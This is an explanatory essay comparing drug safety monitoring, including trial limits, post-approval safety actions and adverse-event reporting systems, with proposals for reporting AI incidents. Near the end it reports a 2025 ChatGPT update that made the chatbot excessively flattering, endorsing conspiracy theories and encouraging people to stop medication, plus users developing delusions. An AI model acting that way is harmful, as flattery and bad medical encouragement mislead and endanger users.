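# Drug safety monitoring and off-label use as precedents for AI capabilities discovered after release

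## What drug approval establishes and what it leaves unknown

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mainly after a regulator has approved them for sale. It exists because approval rests on limited testing. A company typically gives a new drug to a few hundred or a few thousand people before it applies for approval. Hundreds of thousands may take the drug after approval, and some of its harms and uses are discovered only then. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly test a model, release it, and then learn from the public what else it can do. Drug regulators have spent decades building ways to collect, screen and investigate reports of harm and act on the results. How much of that system can the people who oversee AI models use?

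A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks that its developer did not individually build it to do. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text or computer code in response to a written instruction, or prompt. Some models are hosted on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and whoever runs the servers can change the model or cut off access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and modify the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), and the developer cannot recall the copies. Before release, a developer usually tests a model on sets of questions and tasks, checks whether it could help someone do serious harm, and has testers look for ways around its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and other measures that keep it from giving certain outputs. The results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and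 further training that testers use to bring out what the model can do. A model that fails at a task when given a plain request may succeed with a better prompt or a search engine, so an ability that testers missed differs in kind from a side effect that a trial was too small to detect.

### Trials, the label and two kinds of harm

A company tests a new drug on people in three phases before approval. Phase 1 takes several months and involves 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients, according to the University of North Carolina's *Summary of the clinical trial phases*. Researchers study what the drug does in the body and which side effects appear as they raise the dose. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred people with the disease and lasts from a few months to two years. These groups are too small to show whether the drug benefits patients, according to *Step 3*, a public guide from the US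 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they provide more safety data and help researchers design phase 3. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. By the FDA's figures, about 70 percent of drugs move on from phase 1 and about 33 percent from phase 2, so fewer than one in four drugs that enter phase 1 reach phase 3.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use in a stated population. In written testimony to the US Senate's health committee, Ramachandran (2025) traced this standard to the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, after which the FDA asked manufacturers for robust studies showing that a drug was effective as well as safe for the people it was meant for. The agency has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, but faster routes to approval often let it rely on fewer and shorter ones (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019,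 *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*).

Phase 3 also supplies the basis for the drug's approved label. A US label states the drug's uses and doses, contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take it), warnings and precautions, adverse reactions, and interactions with other drugs. The most serious risks go into a boxed warning, which doctors often call a black box. A doctor who prescribes the drug for a use, dose or patient group that the label does not cover is prescribing it off-label, and the FDA has made no finding about that use.

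An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after someone takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. A trial patient who slips on ice and breaks a wrist has had one. An adverse reaction is a harmful occurrence that somebody at least suspects the drug caused. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* gives both rates for a series of studies that followed patients on marketed medicines. In one study of a drug for inflammatory disease, 26 percent of patients had an adverse event and 15 percent had a suspected reaction. For a gastrointestinal drug, the figures were 40 and 30 percent, and 12 percent of patients had a reaction not listed on the label, which regulators call "unexpected". None of these studies had a comparison group, so somebody had to judge whether the drug plausibly caused each event. A placebo-controlled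 trial gives stronger evidence because researchers can subtract the rate of events in the placebo group from the rate in the treated group.

### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose that none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular reaction. The true rate may still be above zero, since a small group can escape a rare harm by luck. Let *p* be the probability that any one patient suffers the reaction, and assume that one patient's fate has no bearing on another's. The chance that all *n* patients escape is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*:

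(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of the *n* patients in a trial has a particular adverse event, the rule of three puts the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the event's true rate at 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a trial of that size would have no cases less than 5 percent of the time. With 3,000 patients, the top of the usual range for phase 3, the bound is 1 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who summarize medical studies, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, to correct the claim that a drug "was safe" because nobody saw a serious event.

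The same equation also gives the number of patients a trial needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. For a reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000, *n* must be about 3/0.0001, or 30,000.

| Patients treated, no case seen | Upper 95% bound on the true rate | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3% |
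| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A drug that harms 1 person in 10,000 will harm about 100 people if a million take it, but a trial of 3,000 people would most likely have recorded no cases.

Regulators have long accepted this limit. *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), published by the FDA, is a guideline agreed on by regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States. It covers medicines that patients take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. It anticipates about 1,500 treated people in all, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. The last number is based on the rule of three, though the guideline doesn't use that name. If 100 patients go a year with no serious event, the true one-year rate is unlikely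 to exceed 3 percent. The guideline does not expect trials to characterize events that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It calls for more patients in some cases, such as when animal studies or related drugs suggest a late harm, or when the expected benefit is small.

The number of people who take a drug before approval varies widely around that standard. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public assessment reports for 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 333 people for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, and 1,787 for all the others. By the rule of three, if none of 333 people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 110. The median was 9,772 for vaccines, which healthy people take, and 588 for cancer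 medicines. The yearly median also fell, from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 from 2017 onward. Part of the decline is probably due to the kinds of medicine companies now develop, since orphan and narrowly targeted drugs have fewer patients to recruit.

Bouwman and colleagues also compared medicines for long-term use with the guideline. Of 154 such non-orphan medicines, 83 (54 percent) met its recommendation for six months' exposure. Only 14 had a recorded number of patients below 300. The assessment reports gave no six-month figure for the other 57, so some of those may also have met the recommendation. Of 101 orphan medicines for long-term use, only one met it, but the figure was missing for more than half.

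The rule of three assumes that investigators notice every case. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how hard and how long a study looked for harm. The rule also concerns the appearance of only one case, which seldom shows whether the drug was responsible. A single liver failure among 3,000 patients may have been caused by the drug or may have happened anyway. A few cases can be convincing if the reaction hardly ever occurs without the drug. For a common illness such as a heart attack, researchers have to show that it occurs more often in the treated group, which takes far more patients. If 1 patient in 1,000 would have the event anyway and the drug doubles the risk, a standard calculation (80 percent power, 5 percent significance) calls for about 23,500 patients in each arm.

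### What larger trials would not mend

A company could in principle enroll 30,000 patients and still miss important harms, because trials differ from ordinary use in more than size.

A person with high blood pressure may take a drug for thirty years, far longer than the trials that led to its approval. According to the 1995 guideline, most adverse events first appear within the first few months of treatment, so six months is adequate for most trial patients. Because some serious events may appear only later, or become more frequent or severe with time, the guideline also calls for 100 patients to be treated for one year. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* cites earlier work by Yale researchers, who found that most of the trials on which the FDA bases its decisions had fewer than 1,000 patients and ran for six months or less. A six-month trial cannot reveal a harm that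 takes two years to develop, however many patients it enrolls.

Trial participants also differ from the people who will take the drug. Companies generally design their studies to show that a drug works under strict conditions in selected populations, as *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, an earlier European count, describes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) notes that patients who volunteer may be more health-conscious than others, have more advanced disease, or have already tried other treatments without success. Randomly assigning volunteers to drug or placebo keeps the comparison within the trial fair, but it doesn't help predict what will happen to an 85-year-old with kidney disease if the trial enrolled nobody like her.

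Drug interactions add to the problem because patients in ordinary practice often take several medicines at once. Hammad and colleagues give the example of CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs in the body. A medicine that makes the enzyme more active can lower hormone levels from a contraceptive pill and make the pill less effective. A medicine that blocks such an enzyme can raise another drug to toxic levels. An average over all the patients in a trial can hide these effects, and far fewer patients take a particular pair of drugs than enroll in the trial. If 150 of 3,000 trial patients take a certain second drug and none of them has the reaction, the rule of three applies only to those 150 and gives an upper bound of 2 percent on the rate of the reaction with that combination. The trial gives no bound for a combination that no patient took.

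Sometimes approval leaves a drug's benefit uncertain. Under the FDA's accelerated approval program, a drug for a serious condition can reach the market because it improves a surrogate marker, such as tumor size, that researchers hope will predict longer or better life. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two cases in which patients were exposed to a drug's risks for years and the benefit was never confirmed. The FDA gave bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumor growth. The later trial did not show that women lived longer, and the agency revoked the approval in 2011. Hydroxyprogesterone caproate (Makena), a drug against premature birth, was on the market from 2011 until the FDA withdrew its approval on similar grounds in 2023.

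### How much emerges after approval

The best-known count of safety problems found after approval comes from a 2017 paper in JAMA by Downing, Shah and colleagues. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines derived from living organisms) that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted three kinds of events: withdrawals for safety reasons, additions to a drug's boxed warnings, and public FDA safety communications about new risks. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32.0 percent) had at least one event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals.

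Safety events after approval were 3.8 times as frequent among psychiatric drugs as among the drugs Downing and colleagues compared them with, 2.2 times as frequent after accelerated approval, and 1.9 times as frequent when the FDA approved a drug close to its deadline for a decision. They were about half as frequent when the agency finished its review in under 200 days. Applications still under discussion near the deadline may have been more difficult to assess, so the deadline result doesn't prove that rushed reviews miss harms.

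In 2007 Congress gave the FDA wider powers to monitor drugs after approval and to order further studies. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined whether that law had made a difference. They used much the same definition of a safety action as Downing and colleagues and extended the count to 560 drugs approved through 2019, of which 130 (23.2 percent) had an action. Within five years of approval, 20.7 percent of drugs approved before the law took effect had an action, compared with 14.4 percent of later drugs. The rate ratio was 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 1.02), so chance could account for the drop. Even a real drop could reflect either safer drugs or poorer detection, and these data can't distinguish the two. When the FDA did act within five years, it acted sooner under the new law, after a median of 1.8 years rather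 than 3.1.

At first sight, the figures are much higher for cancer drugs with accelerated approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers all 52 new drugs of this kind approved from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 36 (69.2 percent) had been subject to a safety action after approval, the first at a median of 2.2 years. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found the same percentage among 214 drugs for rare diseases.

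| Study | Drugs | What counted as a safety action | Follow-up | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new drugs, 2001–2010 | Safety withdrawal, added boxed warning, safety communication | Median 11.7 years | 32.0% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 new drugs, 2001–2019 | Much the same | Median 12.1 years | 23.2% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | The same kinds, plus new entries under warnings and precautions | At least 4 years | 69.2% |
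| Fan and colleagues | 214 orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Any safety change to the label, suspension or withdrawal | Median 6.7 years | 69.2% |

Most of the gap between 32 and 69 percent comes from differences in what the studies counted (third column). Of the 52 cancer drugs, 33 gained new entries under warnings and precautions, a kind of change that Downing and colleagues did not count. Six gained a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication, and two left the market for safety reasons. These last three groups include at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 percent, which is below the share in the 2017 study, though many of the drugs had a shorter follow-up. Fan and colleagues also found that severe events were a minority, affecting only 14.5 percent of the orphan drugs they studied. In most of those cases, the FDA strengthened a boxed warning that had been on the label since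 approval.

Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so their study cannot show how much of the 69.2 percent is due to accelerated approval. They did find that safety actions were more common among drugs for which the FDA had requested safety analyses as part of the confirmatory studies (12 of 13) than among the others (24 of 39). They take this as a sign that actively looking for harm helps to find it. That is plausible, but the FDA may also have requested safety analyses where it already had concerns, and 13 drugs are too few to separate the two explanations. All four studies count only what the FDA acted on, so they miss any harm that nobody has connected with its drug.

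Companies continue to run trials after approval, but few of these trials test only the approved use. Skydel and colleagues looked at 37 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 without asking for new clinical studies. They found 600 later company trials, nearly three-quarters of them for cancers and blood disorders. Only 72 (12.0 percent) tested just the approved use, while 363 tested the drug against diseases for which it was not originally approved. For 14 of the 37 drugs, no trial tested the original use alone. The median trial had 44 participants. Even if none of them suffers a particular harm, that harm could still affect 1 in 15 people.

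## How suspected drug harms are reported

Regulators depend largely on doctors and patients to tell them about harms that trials missed. A spontaneous report is an unsolicited account, from a doctor, patient or company, of one suspected drug harm. The national and international systems that collect these reports grew out of the thalidomide disaster.

### From thalidomide to the Yellow Card

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, introduced thalidomide in the 1950s as a sedative. Doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness, although nobody had tested it on pregnant women. More than 10,000 children in dozens of countries were born with severe deformities after their mothers took it. Many had phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs fail to develop and the hands or feet grow close to the trunk.

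The first warnings about thalidomide concerned numb hands and feet, not birth defects. Two German neurologists, Ralf Voss and Horst Frenkel, saw patients with these symptoms in October 1959 and reported the cases at a conference in 1960, according to The Conversation's *Remind me again, what is thalidomide*. Packs of the drug then carried a warning, and some German states began to require a prescription. At a pediatric meeting in October 1960, two other physicians described two infants with unusual deformities. No one publicly linked the deformities to the drug for another year.

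Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, linked thalidomide to the malformations partly through the nerve damage. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide* recounts that he began to suspect the drug because the mother of a malformed baby had developed tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it. He found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, and he presented the result in Düsseldorf on November 18, 1961. The geography and timing of the cases also fitted. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany none, according to Sydney University Press's account of the epidemic. Many of the mothers had taken the drug late in the second month of pregnancy, when a fetus's limbs form, according to Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare*, a press account from the period.

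On December 16, 1961, *The Lancet* printed a short letter about thalidomide from William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia. The drug's UK seller had announced its withdrawal in Britain two weeks earlier, after reports from abroad. McBride wrote that about 1.5 percent of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he had seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. He did not say how many patients he had seen. He ended by asking whether other readers had seen the same thing. At the time, a doctor who suspected a drug could write to a journal or to the manufacturer, but no public body was responsible for comparing reports from different doctors.

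Britain created such a body soon afterward. *Seeing yellow* (Killgore, 2015) describes how Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the government's new committee on drug safety, asked a young physician named Bill Inman to design an early-warning procedure. The Yellow Card scheme opened in 1964, and Dunlop wrote to every doctor in the country to explain it. He asked them to report suspicions without waiting for proof. Reporting was voluntary and confidential, and Dunlop promised that nobody would use a report to discipline a doctor or question the cost of a prescription. Forty years later, a government review, *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (Metters, 2004), recommended keeping all of these principles unchanged. By then the scheme had received nearly 500,000 reports.

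The World Health Organization (WHO) started its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968 with ten countries, so that their combined reports might reveal harms too rare to stand out in one country's reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden has run the programme's database, VigiBase, since 1978. By February 2025 the programme had more than 180 members, covering nearly 99 percent of the world's population, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The global medicines safety database*.

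### The path of one report

Suppose a doctor admits a man whose skin turned yellow three weeks after he started a new drug. Tests show severe liver damage, and she suspects the drug caused it. She can report the case to the FDA or tell the manufacturer, which then has a legal duty to act. Say she calls the manufacturer.

The company's safety staff first check that they have a valid case. It needs four elements:

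- a patient whom they can identify, though initials or an age will do and a name is unnecessary
- a reporter whom they can identify, here the doctor
- a suspected drug
- an adverse event

The first two elements let staff go back with questions and recognize the same case if it is reported twice. If any of the four is missing, the company has to look for it before the case counts. The company is not allowed to drop a case because it thinks the drug didn't cause the harm. It also asks for details that will help someone judge the cause later, such as the dose, the dates, the man's medical history and whether he improved after he stopped the drug. It records his other medicines too. The person who files the report marks each drug as suspected, as interacting with another drug, or as concomitant, meaning the patient was taking it but nobody suspects it of causing the harm.

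Next, a coder translates the doctor's words into a standard vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes the five levels of its terms. "Feeling queasy", for example, is a lowest-level term. It belongs to the preferred term "nausea", then to a high-level term for nausea and vomiting, then to a high-level group for digestive symptoms, and finally to the organ class "gastrointestinal disorders". Analysts usually count preferred terms, so the coder's choice affects the count. The Ohio case could go under "hepatic failure", "acute hepatic failure", "drug-induced liver injury" or "jaundice", and ten similar cases could be scattered over all four. Analysts can gather them again with Standardized MedDRA Queries, which are ready-made sets of related terms that come in narrow and broad versions.

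A company's deadline for reporting an event depends partly on whether the event is serious. An event is serious if it kills the patient, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. In the United States, a company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. Other events go into periodic reports. In Europe, companies have 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction, whether or not the label mentions it, and 90 days to report non-serious ones. The day the company receives the information counts as day 0. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), companies met each of these deadlines for at least 80 percent of their reports in 2025, and national authorities did so for at least 70 percent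 of theirs.

The company sends the Ohio case to the FDA as an electronic file in the international E2B format. Until this year, the file would have gone into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On March 11, 2026, the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS and the separate databases for vaccines and animal drugs, as CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* explains. The FDA plans to use the same platform for consumer complaints and whistleblower reports. The change affects how the agency stores and publishes reports, but not companies' duty to submit them, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

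The Ohio man's case of liver damage can appear in two databases besides the FDA's. Each member of the WHO programme has a national center that must regularly send its data to VigiBase, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. If the drug is also on sale in Europe, the company must submit the case to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database for the European Economic Area. In 2025, 64 percent of the reports that EudraVigilance received on marketed medicines came from outside that area.

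### Who reports, and how much

Companies have the main legal duty to report suspected drug harms. In the United States and Britain, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report a suspected drug reaction but are not required to, while some other countries require doctors to report. Britain's Yellow Card scheme at first accepted reports only from doctors and dentists. It later added coroners, pharmacists and nurses, and has since added patients, according to the University of Leeds' *How do you report adverse drug reactions?*

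EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines in 2025, including follow-ups with new information about earlier cases. The reports covered about 1.13 million individual cases. Companies sent 86 percent of the reports and national authorities sent the rest. About 6 percent originally came from patients or consumers in Europe, and the number of those reports fell 11 percent from the year before.

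| Database | Run by | What it collects | Reports at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO | Reports from the national centers of member countries | 42.4 million |
| EudraVigilance | European Medicines Agency | Medicines on sale or in trials in the European Economic Area | 31.3 million, on 17.9 million cases |
| FAERS, now in AEMS | FDA | Drugs and biologics | 26.3 million |
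| VAERS, now in AEMS | FDA and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Vaccines | 2.7 million |
| JADER | Japan's medicines agency | Drugs | 0.9 million |

These totals overlap heavily. All except the EudraVigilance total come from *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (2026), in which Panajotovikj and Mestres compared VigiBase with the American databases FAERS and VAERS. After removing duplicates, they found that VigiBase shared about 11.1 million reports with FAERS and close to 1.3 million with VAERS.

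### What the reports cannot show

Reports of suspected harms don't show how many people took the drug, so they can't establish how often the harm occurs. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports of liver failure for one drug and 50 for another. If 2 million people take the first drug and 100,000 take the second, the first has one report for every 10,000 users and the second has one for every 2,000. The drug with fewer reports then looks five times as dangerous. Sales figures can provide a rough estimate of the number of users, but the count of harms is also unreliable. Metters notes that some reported reactions turn out not to be reactions, and that nobody knows how many real ones go unreported.

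The standard estimate of how many adverse reactions go unreported comes from a systematic review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). It covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for adverse reactions, for instance by following patients or reading medical records, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting scheme. The median share that went unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. Overall, hospitals did no better than general practices. For serious reactions, the median unreported share was lower in general practice, at 80 percent, but still 95 percent in hospitals.

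The studies' estimates vary too much for the median to work as a correction factor. One hundred reports would represent about 560 cases if 82 percent of reactions go unreported, but 5,000 if 98 percent do.

Later figures vary just as much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin dies and peels away in sheets. Only 4 percent of the 674 episodes in Canada over six years were reported to the national monitoring program. At a single Australian center, 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, but less than half of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction, had one. Even serious reactions can go unreported, though a hospital with an interest in the subject can do far better than average.

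Some of the gap comes from doctors and nurses who recognize a reaction but don't report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey in which 50 of 132 health professionals said they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Only half of those who had ever filed a report said they always reported suspected reactions. The rest of the gap comes from reactions that nobody recognizes, which a survey can't measure. Making reporting mandatory seems to help little. Metters considered it for Yellow Cards but decided against it because countries that had tried it had not raised their reporting rates.

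Duplicate reports inflate the count. A patient, a doctor and a hospital pharmacist may each report the same event. If someone publishes the case in a journal, every company that sells the drug may report it again. To prevent this, the European Medicines Agency reads the literature on companies' behalf for some medicines. Its staff also assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates in 2025 and produced 106,666 merged reports. Matching is difficult because privacy rules keep names out of reports and because two reporters may give different dates or code the same event differently.

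Doctors and patients report more cases of a suspected harm, including old ones, after a news story, a regulator's warning or a lawsuit. They also tend to report more while a drug is new. A sudden rise in reports may therefore mean that the drug is doing more harm, that more people are taking it, or that more people have heard about the problem.

### Why it still works

The reporting system misses most cases and can't be used to calculate a rate, but it covers every drug on the market, every combination that patients take, and every year a drug is on sale. Nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, and anyone can suggest that a drug is to blame. The James Lind Library gives the example of diethylstilbestrol, a hormone that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women. The mother of a young woman with a rare vaginal tumor suggested that the cause might be the drug she herself had taken two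 decades earlier.

The scheme works best for harms that rarely occur without the drug. If a million people take a drug that harms 1 in 10,000 of them, and 6 percent of cases reach the regulator, the drug causes 100 cases and the regulator receives six reports. If the harm is a rare disease that would strike only one in a million of these people anyway, the regulator would expect almost no reports by chance, and six would stand out. If the harm is a heart attack, which might strike 1 in 1,000 of them anyway, there would be 1,000 cases and 60 reports without any effect of the drug. Six more would not stand out, because a count of about 60 can easily vary by eight. In practice the heart attacks would be even harder to spot, because few doctors would suspect a drug when an older patient has one. Regulators have statistical methods for finding unusual combinations of drug and event, but those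 methods depend on doctors and others filing reports.

Thalidomide's harm was easy to notice because the defect was visible at birth, almost unheard of before, and concentrated among the children of women who had taken one drug in the same few weeks of pregnancy. A harm without those features can go unnoticed for a long time. Doctors first linked aspirin with Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children, 80 years after the drug went on sale, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Recognising adverse events and using the Yellow Card system*.

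Regulators still rely on reports for much of their work. In 2025 the European Union's safety committee took up 60 signals. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a drug and an effect and is strong enough to investigate. According to the European Medicines Agency, EudraVigilance data formed part of the evidence for 85 percent of the signals. By the end of the year, the committee had recommended changes to the product information in response to 26 of the 60.

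A few reports can be enough for regulators to act. On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's new COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. They had six reports of a severe clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Doctors rarely see the two together. All six patients were women between 18 and 48 who had fallen ill 6 to 13 days after the injection. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then. European regulators had linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine only a week before, so American doctors knew what to look for.

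The agencies had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, when they lifted the pause on April 23. The number of doses had grown only to about 8 million, so the reported rate had roughly doubled in ten days. Doctors probably recognized or reported some of the additional cases because of the announcement.

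## How AI incidents are reported

By 1964 a British doctor who suspected that a drug had harmed a patient could send a Yellow Card to one official committee. AI has no reporting system as general as this. Researchers and volunteers compile databases of AI incidents, largely from news stories. Scholars have proposed reporting systems modelled on those for drug safety, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some developers to report serious incidents to a public body.

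### Databases built from news stories

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main collections define the term differently. The AI Incident Database, a non-governmental project, includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. The AIAAIC Repository also includes events that could have caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident by harm that has occurred, such as an injury or a violation of human rights. If a chatbot told a patient to take ten times the right dose and a pharmacist caught the mistake, the AI Incident Database would count it as an incident. The OECD's definition would exclude it, though the OECD's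 public monitor also tracks "hazards", or potential dangers.

The collections have no agreed way to count incidents either. A drug report concerns one patient, so a hundred patients with liver failure count as a hundred cases. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether the same failure in many deployments of one AI model is one incident or many.

The OECD's monitor scans headlines around the world, while the AI Incident Database relies on submissions and runs a leaderboard to encourage them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based collections capture only a fraction of AI harms, and that these collections favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widely spread harm. A news story may also reveal little about how a particular model behaves. In *Aggregated Individual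 Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) cite an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, where the complaint was about the police's use of the software rather than any particular error it made. A valid drug report, by contrast, must name a suspected product and something that happened to a patient.

### Proposals modelled on drug reporting

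Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose that governments adapt adverse event reporting to AI. Anyone who designs such a system, they write, has to specify six things:

- which events people must report, and which they may report
- what a report contains and how to submit it
- who reports
- how soon
- who receives the information and how they use it
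- which penalties and protections give people a reason to report

The 11 American systems surveyed cover fields including drugs, vaccines, aviation, cars, cybersecurity and leaks of personal data. Several require manufacturers to report and let everyone else do so voluntarily. Pilots who report to NASA's voluntary system gain protection from penalties such as a suspended license. All 11 systems give the public at least partial access to the data. The AI Incident Database is the only one that covers AI in general, and it offers no formal legal protection to people who report.

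Gailmard and colleagues derive a two-part scheme from these precedents. The law would require the main developers to report severe events on a short, clearly defined list, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report anything else voluntarily. They argue that a long or vague list would swamp the agency with trivial reports, and that lawmakers can extend a short one as the agency gains experience.

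A short list doesn't fit the problem in the paper's title well, because nobody can list an event that nobody has foreseen. Drug rules avoid this problem because they define a serious event by its outcome for the patient, however the drug caused it. One item that Gailmard and colleagues suggest, "emergent malicious behavior", is broad enough to cover some unforeseen events, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as malicious. Gailmard and colleagues also concede that AI reports, like drug reports, can't show the size of a risk by themselves, and that only someone who recognizes that something went wrong can report it.

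Adverse event reporting had official support in California before the state legislated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, made it one of eight principles and noted that existing regulators might be able to deal with the risks that reports revealed without new powers specific to AI. Gailmard and Spence, who were in the writing group, also wrote Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) with Daniel Ho, a senior adviser to the same project. That paper warns against repeating the experience with social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers were largely unaware of them until they became crises.

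A proposal from medicine follows drug safety more closely. "Algorithmovigilance", a word coined in 2021, means pharmacovigilance for algorithms in health care. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) applies five drug safety practices to these algorithms: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, assessment of causes, and publication of known harms. Under the proposal, anyone in contact with an AI system could report a suspected harm, including patients, nurses, hospitals and developers.

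An AI incident report would contain more technical detail than a drug report. If software misses a tumor on a scan, the fault could lie with the scanner, the program that prepared the image, the model, or the radiologist who read the result. The report would therefore give the model's version, the hardware, the data processing steps, the other systems that influenced the result, and the sequence of events. These details would help investigators identify other possible causes, as the list of a patient's other medicines does in a drug report. Investigators would then try to reproduce the error and remove components one at a time to find its source. The corresponding test in drug safety is to give a patient the suspected drug again, which can be dangerous. Rerunning software on a stored scan harms nobody, but it is possible only if somebody has kept the same version.

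Balendran and colleagues also want each system to come with a document that lists its known adverse events by seriousness and frequency, as a European drug's product information does. In that information, "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. Calculating a frequency requires a denominator, either the number of people exposed or the number of uses. A hospital could count how many scans its software reads, but only the developer can count the uses of a hosted chatbot. Nobody can count the uses of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

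Dai and colleagues want reports from the public and emphasize combining them. Their main example is an update OpenAI made to ChatGPT in the third week of April 2025. Users complained online that the chatbot had become excessively flattering, and some posted conversations in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update by April 29. Dai and colleagues argue that likes and reposts on X in effect combined individual complaints and showed that the problem was common. Around the same time, threads on Reddit described people who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but brought no comparable response. The delusions were harder to fix than a bad update, and the accounts were individual stories, which made a pattern less visible.

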